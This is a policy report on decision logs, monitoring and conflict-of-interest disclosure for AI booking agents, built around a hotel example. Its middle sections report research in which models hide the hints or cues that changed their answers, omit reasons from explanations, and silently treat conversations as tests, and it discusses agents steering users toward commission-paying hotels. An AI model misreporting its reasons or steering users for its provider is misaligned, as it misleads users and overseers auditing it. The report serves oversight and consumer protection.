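Some laws already require people to record or explain what they turn down. The EU's 2014 directive on public procurement comes closest to requiring a full decision log. An authority that awards a large contract must write a report that names the bidders it rejected, explains why they lost and why the winner won, and records any conflicts of interest it detected and what it did about them. Losing bidders can ask why they lost, and the authority must answer within 15 days. It must keep its documentation for at least three years. A similar report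 on the hotel booking would include both the reason for rejecting Hotel B and the commission from Hotel C.

US lenders must explain their rejections, but they do not have to list alternatives. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a loan application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days. It must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. A lender cannot simply reply that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

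A traditional scorecard gives points for things like income and payment history, so a lender that uses one can find the reasons for its decision by calculating which factors lowered the applicant's score the most. A language model that compares hotels has no such scorecard, so its provider would find it much harder to meet a requirement for accurate reasons.

US brokers have to compare options, but they do not always have to record the comparison. Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2019, requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest. The Commission said that brokers should consider reasonably available alternatives among the products they offer. They do not have to examine every investment on the market, and they may decide which recommendations to document based on risk.

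A duty with this limit would not cover the $140 hotel missing from the agent's sources, even if the deployer had connected the agent only to platforms that pay the deployer.

### Would similar duties work for agents?

Procurement reports are practical partly because bids arrive in writing by a deadline, so everyone knows what the options were, and the authority announces its criteria before it reads them. An agent that searches a booking platform also receives a definite list, but its criteria are looser, because "well-rated" can mean several things. The log could reduce this problem if the agent recorded its interpretation of the request before it searched, since it could otherwise adjust the interpretation to fit the hotel it had already chosen.

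Human record-keeping also takes time, so lawmakers tend to reserve the heaviest duties for large decisions. The EU procurement directive, for example, applies to central government purchases of goods only above roughly €140,000. An agent's software can save the list of candidates automatically, which makes the options layer feasible even for small purchases such as a hotel room, though storage and privacy protection still cost money.

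Finding someone to challenge a bad decision is harder. A losing bidder knows it took part and may have lost a contract worth millions. A rejected borrower also knows what happened and has a reason to ask why. But Hotel B does not know the agent looked at it, and the traveller has only $30 at stake.

Totals would be more useful to hotels than a notice for every rejection. A provider could tell Hotel B how often its agent had considered the hotel in the past month, and how often the agent had chosen a more expensive one with the same rating and terms. If 100,000 bookings each involved five candidates, providers would have to send 400,000 individual notices, and a hotel would learn almost nothing from a single one.

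Business customers are in a stronger position than individual travellers. A company that books thousands of trips a year through an agent can make access to the logs a condition of its contract, and it has enough bookings to look for patterns itself.

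## Can a decision log be trusted, and what does it cost?

Even if a log covers an agent's actions, options and reasons, its reliability depends heavily on the provider that keeps it. The agent's stated reasons may be false, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether entries are missing. The log would also contain personal data and business secrets. Most of these problems have partial remedies, which work best for the record of options, because outsiders can check the logged prices and ratings against other records.

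### Testing whether stated reasons are true

In the sample entry, the agent rejected Hotel B for its "less convenient location". A language model could give that reason even if it rejected the hotel because of an instruction to favour partners. Researchers study such explanations with a hint test, in which they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

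A typical hint, as worded in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), begins "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is". A second language model then judges whether the explanation acknowledges the hint. A keyword search would be less reliable, since a model can mention a hint that had no effect on its answer.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. A model whose developer had rewarded it for bookings at partner hotels might be just as unlikely to mention the partnership.

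In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, most of them newer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The exact figures are uncertain because three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

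Young also compared the reasoning that models write before answering with the answers themselves. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. If a provider asks its agent for a short reason after each choice, the result will probably resemble the answers more than the reasoning. A log that keeps the original reasoning would therefore be more informative, though still incomplete.

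An agent is likely to encounter a commission in a different place from these hints, such as in a "preferred partner" label on a booking platform's search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested whether the location matters (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, 2026). They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with signs of the user's views. The wording of the signs was the same whether they appeared in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as old emails.

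When an answer followed the user's views, all 15 models were less likely to record the decision to tailor it if the signs of those views came through the tool rather than in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The experiment used signs of users' opinions, not commissions, so it is only an indirect guide to hotel bookings. But it suggests that putting test hints in the user's message makes agents' explanations look more complete than they are.

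A regulator might try to solve this by requiring agents to explain how each source shaped the choice. When Gema and colleagues gave the models a similar instruction, the gap narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven where it narrowed, the main reason was that the models became worse at reporting the influence of the user's message.

Gema and colleagues also measured how much seeing the reasoning helps a model judge whether an answer followed the user's views. They asked GPT-5.6-Luna to make this judgment first without the reasoning and then with it. When the signs of those views had come through a tool, the reasoning made no detectable difference, though it helped a weaker monitoring model slightly.

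*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can leave out one influence and still describe others correctly. Hotel B might really be further from the centre, and that might have counted against it alongside the commission. A traveller could find that explanation useful, but an investigator looking for steering could not rely on it, because it leaves out the commission.

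### Reading a model's internal activity

If the written reasons are unreliable, investigators might instead examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that make up its internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the numbers from that description. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers cannot check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes. They judge it by how accurately the second copy can rebuild the activation.

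The method revealed signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating some conversations as tests without mentioning this in its replies. The method's descriptions also contained false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might include a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

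The method could check the reason for rejecting Hotel B only if it showed what caused the choice. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on a small model, Qwen3-8B. They gave Qwen 30 questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got that last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the mistake. Another model then tried to work out the cause from a description of Qwen's activations.

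Bazzani and Mossing made several improvements to the method, which raised its scores on most of their tests but not on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Describing every word of a long transcript also takes too much computation. Averaging the activations over a longer passage reduces the computation but can hide a signal that appears at only one point.

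Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, reached a similar result with more varied examples. In one, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading labels. They then asked other models to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including the one from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, did not improve the predictions over reading the transcript alone.

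The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but when the feature changed the behaviour, they stated the connection in only 0.6% of cases. In the hotel example, a description might mention a partner label and Hotel C without saying that the label led to the choice.

When Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of these experiments, the models became better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, including in settings the training had not covered. Training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results. A model would need to give such explanations to fill in a log's reasons column, and a provider that earns commissions would have little incentive to train it to do so.

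A logging rule can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring a record of what went into the model. If the log includes the system prompt, the search results in their original order and the stored facts about the user, a regulator can see whether the agent had an instruction to favour partners. A paired test can then check whether the instruction or the commission affects the agent's choices.

The stated reasons are still worth keeping if they are specific enough to check. For example, if the log records that Hotel B is two kilometres further from the station than Hotel C and a map contradicts this, the provider can be asked to explain the discrepancy.

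### A cheaper hotel that never reached the agent

Recording the model's inputs does not reveal a hotel that was missing from them. Suppose Hotel F charges $140 and has the same rating and terms as Hotel B, which charges $150. The agent never receives Hotel F's listing, and this time it books Hotel B. The log lists five hotels and shows that the agent chose the cheapest of those with equal ratings and terms, so the booking looks correct even though the traveller paid $10 more than necessary.

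Hotel F may be missing because the booking platform placed it on a page that the agent did not open, or because the hotel's own website blocked the agent. To see how common such barriers are, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested 555 merchants' websites with automated tools that openly identified themselves. The tools could not read the home page of 105 sites (18.9%), including 15 of the 35 travel sites (43%).

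The sample consisted of merchants that two payment companies publicly name as clients, so it may not represent the whole market. The result also depends on the kind of agent. In a closer study of four merchants, three blocked the automated tools at their offer pages, but an AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser could read all three sites.

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) warn that platforms also degrade agents' access, often in secret. An agent might then receive a slow or incomplete page without any sign of a problem. Pattison and colleagues want platforms to disclose how they treat agents, and agents to identify their purpose and the person who authorised them. The platform's disclosure would help to explain gaps in an agent's log that the agent itself could not detect.

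The log can at least record the gaps the agent detects. It could list each search, the number of results, how many the agent read and which sites blocked it. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues distinguish between terms that a page leaves unclear and terms on a page that the tool could not open. A log could do the same, recording a blocked site as "price unknown" instead of omitting it.

Their method also gives a simple way to report incomplete evidence. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 bookings, of which 600 have complete lists of candidates, and the agent chose the cheapest equivalent hotel in 540 of those. The success rate appears to be 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 54%, if the agent failed in all 400 of the other bookings, to 94%, if it succeeded in all of them. If a provider published only the 90% figure, any failures in the bookings with incomplete lists would not count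 against it.

None of this would reveal a hotel that never appeared in the search results. To find one, an auditor could repeat a sample of searches on other platforms soon after the bookings and look for cheaper equivalent hotels. Finding Hotel F would show that the agent's search was too narrow, but not why.

### An intact log with missing entries

The provider could also remove from the log an option that did reach the agent. Technical safeguards against tampering only partly prevent this. A common one is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone holds an independent copy of the latest fingerprint, the provider cannot change an old entry without detection. But a hash chain cannot detect that the provider never wrote an entry in the first place.

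Zhao illustrates the problem with an invented company whose agent sends emails. The agent's signed log contains three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway, which all external emails must pass through, recorded four from the same account. The log alone would not reveal this discrepancy. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, or a person may have used the account.

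Zhao also gives a short proof that such a log cannot establish that it is complete. Applied to hotels, the proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent found only Hotels A to E. In the second, it also found Hotel F at $140, but the provider left F out of the log. Both histories produce the same log with the same valid signatures. The claim that the agent booked the cheapest equivalent hotel it found is true in the first history and false in the second, so nobody can confirm it from the log alone.

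One authentic entry like the sample is still enough to disprove the claim. A provider's own log is therefore better evidence of misconduct than of good behaviour, but a dishonest provider has a reason to leave out the most incriminating entries.

Zhao sets out three conditions for confirming a claim about an agent. First, there must be independent evidence that the log covers every relevant action. Second, if the claim involves a person's approval, an independent record must show exactly what that person approved. Third, the auditor must check that the log is complete as well as unaltered. In the sample entry, "approved by the user at 10:04" meets the second condition only if someone else, such as the payment company, recorded an approval for Hotel C at $180.

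Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined how far existing software meets these conditions. The program that passes messages between a model and its tools, called the "harness", usually writes the log. In all 16 frameworks they studied, only the harness wrote the log. In 28 runs, they made one harness leave out or invent a message, and its hash chain still verified every time.

Logs can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. This affected 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from several harnesses would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

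The researchers then deliberately altered records and tested who would notice. Some readers had only the record, while a separate check compared it with a ledger the researchers kept outside the harness.

| Who or what checked the records | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
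| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the outside ledger, on a different set of records | 97% | 0% |

These were records of coding tasks, and the researchers controlled the ledger. For a hotel booking, someone else would have to keep the independent copy. If a small travel company rents its model from a developer, the developer could keep it, since it receives everything the company sends to the model. In one set of tests, copies stored by the model's developer matched the outside ledger exactly. Google and OpenAI deploy models they develop themselves, so a copy they kept would not be independent. The booking platform could instead confirm which hotels it had returned.

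An independent copy would confirm what passed between the model and its tools, but it would not verify the stated reasons. Zhao recommends that the second record-keeper store only the fields needed to check a particular claim. For the hotel booking, the platform could keep the search, the time, and the hotels and prices returned, but not the traveller's name.

### Proving what a hotel displayed

A provider could also falsify the prices in the log. If the agent reads Hotel B's own website, the provider may have the only record of what the page displayed at that moment. A provider that wanted to hide its preference for Hotel C could record Hotel B's price as $190. Hotel C's price would be harder to falsify, because the traveller has a receipt from Hotel C but none from Hotel B, which the agent rejected.

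De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found this dependence when they studied four merchants more closely. Wherever the published terms settled a question about an offer, the agent's own record was the only evidence available before payment. They classify other kinds of evidence by what each can establish. The classes would apply to Hotel B as follows.

| Evidence | What it could establish |
|---|---|
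| The agent's own record | The provider reports that the page displayed $150 |
| Hotel B's digitally signed offer | Hotel B committed itself to $150 |
| An independent witness's copy of the page | The page displayed $150 at a particular time |
| The payment company's record | The traveller paid Hotel C $180, with no information about Hotel B |

Signed offers would be the most practical evidence when an agent searches through a platform, because the platform could sign each list of results automatically. Google's payment protocol for agents already requires merchants to sign the checkout they offer, but a signed checkout covers only the chosen product. That requirement would have to extend to search results before it could protect Hotel B.

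An independent witness would have to see the same page as the agent, and hotel pages can change with the booking dates. At one hotel in the study, a statement about a mandatory nightly fee appeared for the site's default dates but not for the dates the researchers had chosen. If the witness copied the page for the wrong dates, an auditor could accuse an honest agent of recording a false price.

Even an accurate copy may not show the full price. In a separate assessment of 330 online merchants, automated checks could determine the full price at only 18. US rules require hotels to advertise a total price, but that total may exclude government charges. In the sample entry, the agent rejected Hotel E because taxes put it over $200. If the page did not state the taxes, the log should mark the price with taxes as an estimate.

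### Personal data in the log

Keeping independent copies of a log makes it more trustworthy but also shares its contents with more companies. A hotel request can reveal when someone will be away from home, whom they are travelling with and whether they have a disability. The agent may also store an estimate of their wealth. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies must limit the personal data they collect and how long they keep it. They must also secure that data, which can require detailed monitoring.

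In comments to the US standards agency NIST, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) calls this conflict the "Telemetry Paradox". It argues that companies record too little because they cannot predict which records regulators will consider excessive. ICLE is a think tank that prefers technical standards to prescriptive mandates, and its comments concern monitoring for security rather than commercial steering.

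In the US as well, a company could face penalties for monitoring too little or for keeping too much data. In its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the Federal Trade Commission established that using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards can be unlawful. In another case, it ordered the alcohol delivery company Drizly to delete data that no longer served a legitimate business purpose.

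ICLE supports its argument with economic models and with studies of how the GDPR affected apps and web technology. It does not measure how much agent providers log, so the size of the problem is uncertain. It accepts that some limits protect people, such as those that stop employers from reusing security records to assess staff.

It proposes that NIST classify records by sensitivity. The least sensitive would include error codes and basic details of each tool call. Those may be enough to detect a break-in, but a log limited to them would leave out Hotel B. Most of the options layer describes businesses rather than people, so a provider could keep the hotels' prices, ratings and terms for years and delete the traveller's name much sooner.

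Deleting more than that can make the log misleading. If the traveller needed step-free access and Hotel B had none, the agent was right to reject it. Without a record of that need, the rejection would look like steering. A provider could keep a general note that Hotel B failed one of the traveller's requirements and store the requirement separately, under stricter access rules.

Auditors also need information about users to detect some forms of steering. In the flight experiments, models recommended sponsored options more often to richer customers. An auditor could not find that pattern if the provider had removed every sign of wealth from the logs. Replacing those details with broad income bands would keep the pattern detectable while revealing less about each person.

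*Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes the same trade-off for discrimination by shops. An agent that pays with a single-use card and hides its user's identity gives the shop no basis for treating that person differently. But if discrimination happens anyway, the victim has no records to prove it. The protection also fails if the shop can identify the buyer through a delivery address or payment data. The agent's provider still knows who the user is even when Hotel B does not, so the provider's log may become the only place where unequal treatment is visible.

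### The cost of storing and reading logs

Decision logs would be cheap to store but could be expensive to read. The following estimate for 100,000 hotel bookings assumes that a short entry contains 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure text) and that a full record includes six web pages of 10,000 tokens each. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues captured an average of six pages per task in their four detailed assessments.

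The estimate for AI readers uses the Claude Opus prices that Karvonen and colleagues give, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and assumes a 100-token verdict on each booking. It assumes that human readers cost $40 an hour and take five minutes to read a short entry or 30 minutes to read a full record.

| For 100,000 bookings | Short entries | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Storage as plain text, at four bytes per token | 0.4 gigabytes | 24 gigabytes |
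| Reading by AI | $750 | $30,250 |
| Reading by people | About $333,000 | $2 million |

At these prices, an AI model could read every short entry for less than one cent per booking, compared with a commission of $27. But the models Dai and colleagues tested often missed altered records, so this check may not be reliable. Ordinary software could compare the prices and ratings in every entry at almost no cost and flag each booking in which the agent passed over a cheaper equivalent. People could then examine a sample of the flagged bookings.

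A random sample of 400 bookings would estimate how often the agent passes over cheaper equivalents to within about five percentage points, at a 95% confidence level. Reading the 400 full records would take people 200 hours and cost $8,000. A sample this size works well for common behaviour but can easily miss rare cases. If the provider steered one booking in 1,000, the sample would have roughly a two-in-three chance of containing no steered bookings.

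Establishing the cause would cost more per case. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on each investigation, in which an AI agent changed a prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured the effects. At that price, investigating 400 bookings would cost $400 to $800, though bookings that involve live searches would probably cost more because most of the prompts in the study were simpler.

### Trade secrets and access

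Providers may object that the logs would reveal their system prompts, ranking methods and contracts with hotels. A competitor with enough entries could work out much of the ranking method even without the prompt. Hotels could also use the entries to manipulate the ranking. The logs could also reveal other companies' secrets, such as confidential rates that a hotel offers a platform. ICLE notes that US law protects trade secrets only if their owners take reasonable measures to keep them secret, so a provider that gave everyone its logs could lose that protection.

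These concerns justify restricting access, but different readers need different parts of the log. A traveller could see the hotels, prices and reasons for their own booking, which would reveal little about the ranking method. A regulator could receive many entries without names and match them with the provider's commission contracts. A court could order the full record, including the system prompt, for a particular dispute and keep it confidential.

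The provider could also give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each system prompt on the day it comes into use. This would not reveal the text, but if a court later demanded the prompt, the fingerprint would show whether the provider had produced the same version. The regulator would still need evidence that the agent used this version for the booking. An independent copy of the messages to the model could provide that evidence.

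Letting only regulators and courts see the logs would protect secrets best, but few people could then report a problem. Travellers would not learn that Hotel B was $30 cheaper, so they would have no reason to complain. The regulator would have to find suspicious bookings itself, which would require enough staff and the legal power to request logs before anyone complained.

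## Which commercial ties would have to be disclosed, and to whom?

The log entry for the hotel booking has no field for the $27 that Hotel C pays the provider. A disclosure rule would fill that gap, but lawmakers would have to decide which ties matter enough to report, and whether the provider should report them to the traveller, a regulator or other software. A commission on a single booking is the easy case. US and EU law already covers some paid recommendations and rankings, but most of it is designed for people who read a page before buying. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed rules for agents that buy on their own.

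### Seven kinds of tie

The examples below assume that Hotel C makes a profit of $60 on the $180 room. All the figures except the commission are invented.

| Tie | Example | What the provider gains from this booking |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Hotel C's chain spends $2 million a year on ads in the provider's other products | Nothing directly, but the chain may spend less if it gets few bookings |
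| Commission | Hotel C pays 15% of the room price | $27 |
| Affiliate fee | A travel site pays a fixed fee for each customer the agent sends who then books | $5 |
| Revenue share | A booking platform pays the provider 2% of everything the agent's users spend there | $3.60 |
| Own products | The provider owns Hotel C | $60 |
| Shareholding | The provider owns 12% of the company that owns Hotel C | $7.20, as its share of the profit |
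| Data licence | Hotel C's chain lets the developer train models on its guest reviews at a reduced price | Nothing directly, but perhaps a cheaper renewal |

The revenue share gives the provider more reason to favor the platform than to favor Hotel C in particular. If Hotel B were on the same platform, the provider would earn $3.00 from it, only 60 cents less than from Hotel C. The provider would earn nothing from a $140 hotel that sells rooms only through its own website. A notice about Hotel C alone would not disclose this conflict, which affects where the agent searches.

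### When is a tie "material"?

If providers reported every tie, users would struggle to find the important ones, so most rules cover only "material" ties. The best-known test is in the Endorsement Guides of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The Guides call for disclosure of connections between an endorser and a seller that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of an endorsement (quoted in Genasci Smith and colleagues). The duty applies when a significant minority of the audience does not understand or expect the connection.

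The FTC only has to show that knowing about a financial tie might change how much people trust a recommendation, whether or not the tie changed the recommendation itself. Genasci Smith and colleagues instead propose a test that covers commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions. The two tests can produce different results. Suppose the provider owns shares in Hotel C but has kept that fact out of the agent's training, instructions and data. The shares could hardly influence the agent's choice, but many travellers would want to know about them.

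Commissions and affiliate fees easily pass both tests, because the provider earns the money only if the agent picks a particular vendor or site. It is harder to decide whether to exempt small amounts. Under the Guides, some connections are too insignificant to matter. But the models in the flight experiments did not respond consistently to the size of the commission, so an exemption based on the amount could cover ties that influence many bookings.

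Some ownership ties are more obvious to users than others. People who use Amazon's shopping agent probably expect it to offer Amazon's own products, though they may not expect it to rank those products above better ones. Few travellers would guess that an agent's provider owned Hotel C if the hotel had an unrelated brand name.

A law that covers partial ownership needs a threshold. Under EU insurance law, a broker must tell customers if it owns at least 10% of an insurer, or if an insurer owns at least 10% of the broker. By this standard, a provider would have to report a 12% stake in Hotel C's owner but not a 9% stake, even though the 9% stake would earn it $5.40 from the booking, more than the affiliate fee. Disclosure should cover holdings in both directions, as the insurance rule does. For example, Amazon and Google are shareholders in Anthropic, so an agent built on Anthropic's Claude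 may have to choose between a shop owned by one of Anthropic's investors and a rival shop.

Advertising and data licences are the hardest to assess because neither produces a payment for the booking itself. A provider could argue that its advertising department has no contact with the team that builds the agent. If that is true, the advertising may not influence the agent's choice, but users cannot check whether the two are separate. A licence for guest reviews could influence the model by supplying more text about one chain, even if nobody intended that.

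A provider might also sell data about its users, for instance by telling hotels what users search for. Genasci Smith and colleagues would separately require providers to get users' informed consent before using their data for anything except carrying out their instructions.

### US law on endorsements

The Endorsement Guides explain how the FTC interprets the ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. The guides themselves are not binding, so the agency would still have to prove deception. They define an endorsement as an advertising or promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser.

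A chatbot that writes "I would choose Hotel C" while its provider collects a commission fits this definition fairly well. The 2023 version of the Guides also covers endorsers that only appear to be a person or an institution, which makes the Guides easier to apply to software. A booking the agent makes without comment fits poorly, because the traveller receives a confirmation rather than a recommendation. A company's agent that recommends the company's own goods may not fit either, because the advertiser and the apparent endorser are the same.

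Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that the Guides should in theory apply to agents, but that nobody knows whether or how regulators will enforce them, especially when an agent acts without the consumer's direct involvement. The 2024 FTC cases on AI that they describe were about exaggerated claims for products, such as DoNotPay's "AI lawyer", rather than conflicts of interest.

A closer precedent is the FTC's 2020 case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that LendEDU presented its rankings as objective while selling higher positions to lenders, and its operators agreed to pay $350,000. A provider that advertised its agent as finding "the best hotel for you" could face a similar case if commissions affected the agent's choices. The FTC would find it harder to bring a case against a provider that made no such promise.

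The FTC could instead argue that the practice is unfair. It would have to show a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to many people can count as substantial, and a traveller who never sees Hotel B can hardly avoid overpaying. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC has used this power more often in recent years, including against manipulative website designs, but it is unclear which practices by agents the FTC would consider unfair.

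### EU law on paid rankings

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive deals with rankings more directly. Since May 2022, it has required companies that give consumers search results to clearly disclose advertisements and payments made specifically for a higher ranking. A higher commission counts as such a payment if it leads to a better position, but an ordinary listing fee does not. For example, if hotels normally pay a 10% commission to be listed on a platform, but Hotel C pays 15% to move from the second page to the first, the platform must disclose that Hotel C paid for its higher position.

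The directive also covers companies that let consumers search the offers of several sellers. They must explain the main factors behind the ranking and the relative importance of each. The explanation must be easy to reach from the results, but companies don't have to publish the algorithm. General search engines are exempt from this duty because a separate EU regulation covers their rankings.

An agent that shows five hotels in order could comply with both duties much as a booking site does. It is less clear how the duties apply if the agent shows only Hotel C. The directive defines ranking broadly, as the relative prominence of products by whatever technical means, which could cover a hotel shown alone because it gets all the prominence. But if the agent books without showing anything, the provider has no results page on which to put a notice. CERRE warns that many consumer rules are written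 for a person looking at a screen, and that companies cannot comply with them when agents transact directly through software interfaces.

The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts the largest platforms, but according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it does not clearly categorise AI agents. The firm says the European Commission already treats some AI-enabled services as relevant to the Act's obligations.

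A regulator may need a lot of evidence to prove that a company misled consumers, even when they can see a list of offers. In 2020 Australia's Federal Court found that Trivago, a hotel comparison site, had misled consumers into thinking it would find them the cheapest rates. Its algorithm gave significant weight to the fees that booking sites paid it for clicks, and in 66.8% of listings the top offer cost more than an available alternative. The court later ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. The regulator relied on Trivago's own data and on experts who analysed the algorithm. To bring a similar case over an AI agent, it would need similar access to the provider's records.

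### What the Digital Fairness Act would require of agents

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. It would keep the existing list of banned practices, which includes undisclosed paid ranking, and add new rules for digital markets.

Two articles of the proposal concern agents. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at William Fry, explains that Article 26 covers traders that offer consumers an "automated system". Such a system is software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. The definition does not depend on the one in the AI Act, so it may also cover simpler shopping tools that follow fixed rules. Dolejš's *Evropská komise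 předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports this view from the law firm Bristows and adds that a system is still covered even if its user approves every purchase.

When consumers first use such an agent, they would have to choose how much freedom to give it. They could confirm every contract, confirm only contracts that meet criteria they set (such as a maximum price), or let the agent buy without asking. They could change this setting at any time.

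Article 26(4)(b) would require the agent to disclose any payment its provider gets for suggesting a purchase, and any conflict of interest involving the seller, and then ask the consumer to confirm. This would apply whatever setting the consumer chose. If a traveller had told the agent to book any suitable room under $200 without asking, it could immediately book Hotel B, which has no commercial tie to the provider. But if Hotel C pays the provider for suggesting it, the agent would have to disclose the payment and wait for an answer before booking there.

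Legal 500 describes this as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. It would favour subscription-funded providers, whose agents could act alone, while commission-funded agents would have to keep stopping. But the duty to disclose the payment would not by itself require the agent to prefer Hotel B or even mention it. A notice such as "we earn a commission from this hotel" might comply without telling the traveller that an equivalent room costs $30 less.

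The phrase "any conflict of interest" could cover ties that involve no payment for the booking. A large shareholding in Hotel C probably qualifies, but it is less certain that a data licence or a general advertising contract with the hotel's chain would. A disclosure rule could also miss payments that never reach the provider, such as when Hotel C pays a booking platform to list it first and the agent simply takes the first result.

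Article 26 does not cover financial services, so it would not apply to an agent that chooses a loan. It probably would not apply to a chatbot that only recommends a hotel and links to the hotel's website either, because the chatbot cannot conclude a contract. The provider would then have to follow the general rules on misleading practices and paid rankings.

*Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) contains separate expert assessments of the proposal. Busch, who wrote the CERRE paper, welcomes the rules on buying agents because neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, covers such agents. Busch asked for such rules in August 2025, according to MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025). Dolejš quotes Busch as saying that the duty to inform consumers should keep agents from becoming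 "double agents".

Breaking the new rules would automatically be an unfair practice, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). An authority would therefore not have to show that the hidden commission was likely to change the traveller's decision. In large cross-border cases, the European Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) also lists a ban on conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. Such a ban might stop a provider from routing its commissions through a sister company to avoid disclosing them.

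The proposal still has to go through the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) notes. The rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force. They would apply in full no later than 2030, according to a timeline cited in *Digitalregeln*.

### The disclosure duty proposed at Stanford

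Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a broader duty for the United States. Developers and deployers would both have to disclose any material commercial relationship with outside service providers, such as referral fees, affiliate relationships or revenue sharing, that could influence the agent's decisions. The proposal is based partly on the Endorsement Guides and partly on the common law, under which a human agent must tell the client about facts that matter to the work.

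Including developers is important because only they would know whether they had a contract with Hotel C's chain when they trained the model. The proposal covers a provider's own products through a separate duty not to steer users towards them in ways that materially harm users' interests.

The proposal does not define "material" more precisely, set a minimum payment or prescribe a form for the disclosure. It would need a new law or regulation. The AI AGENT Act, a draft bill in the US Senate, addresses some of the same conflicts. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with sectors that already have strict duties to clients, such as healthcare and finance, so hotel bookings would probably be covered later. The Digital Fairness Act, by contrast, would cover ordinary purchases and leave out financial services.

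### What the traveller and the regulator need

A traveller needs a short notice before the purchase. For the hotel booking, it could read: "Hotel C pays us $27 for this booking. Hotel B has the same rating and terms, costs $150 and pays us nothing." The second sentence is more useful because it shows what the conflict could cost the traveller. If the agent books without asking, the notice can't arrive before the receipt, and by then it helps only travellers who can still cancel for free.

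Frequent disclosure notices could become a nuisance. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticises the Digital Fairness Act for leaving people to protect themselves through settings and repeated choices, and compares its controls on addictive design to cookie banners. AI agents could create the same burden if most vendors pay commissions and travellers have to confirm every booking. It is also unclear whether travellers would act on the notices.

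A regulator needs the contracts behind the notices, including rates, bonus thresholds, start dates and the companies involved, but these details don't have to be shown to the traveller. With the contracts, the regulator could check the $27 figure and look for ties that the provider never disclosed. It could also compare the contracts with decision logs to see whether the agent's choices changed on the day a commission began.

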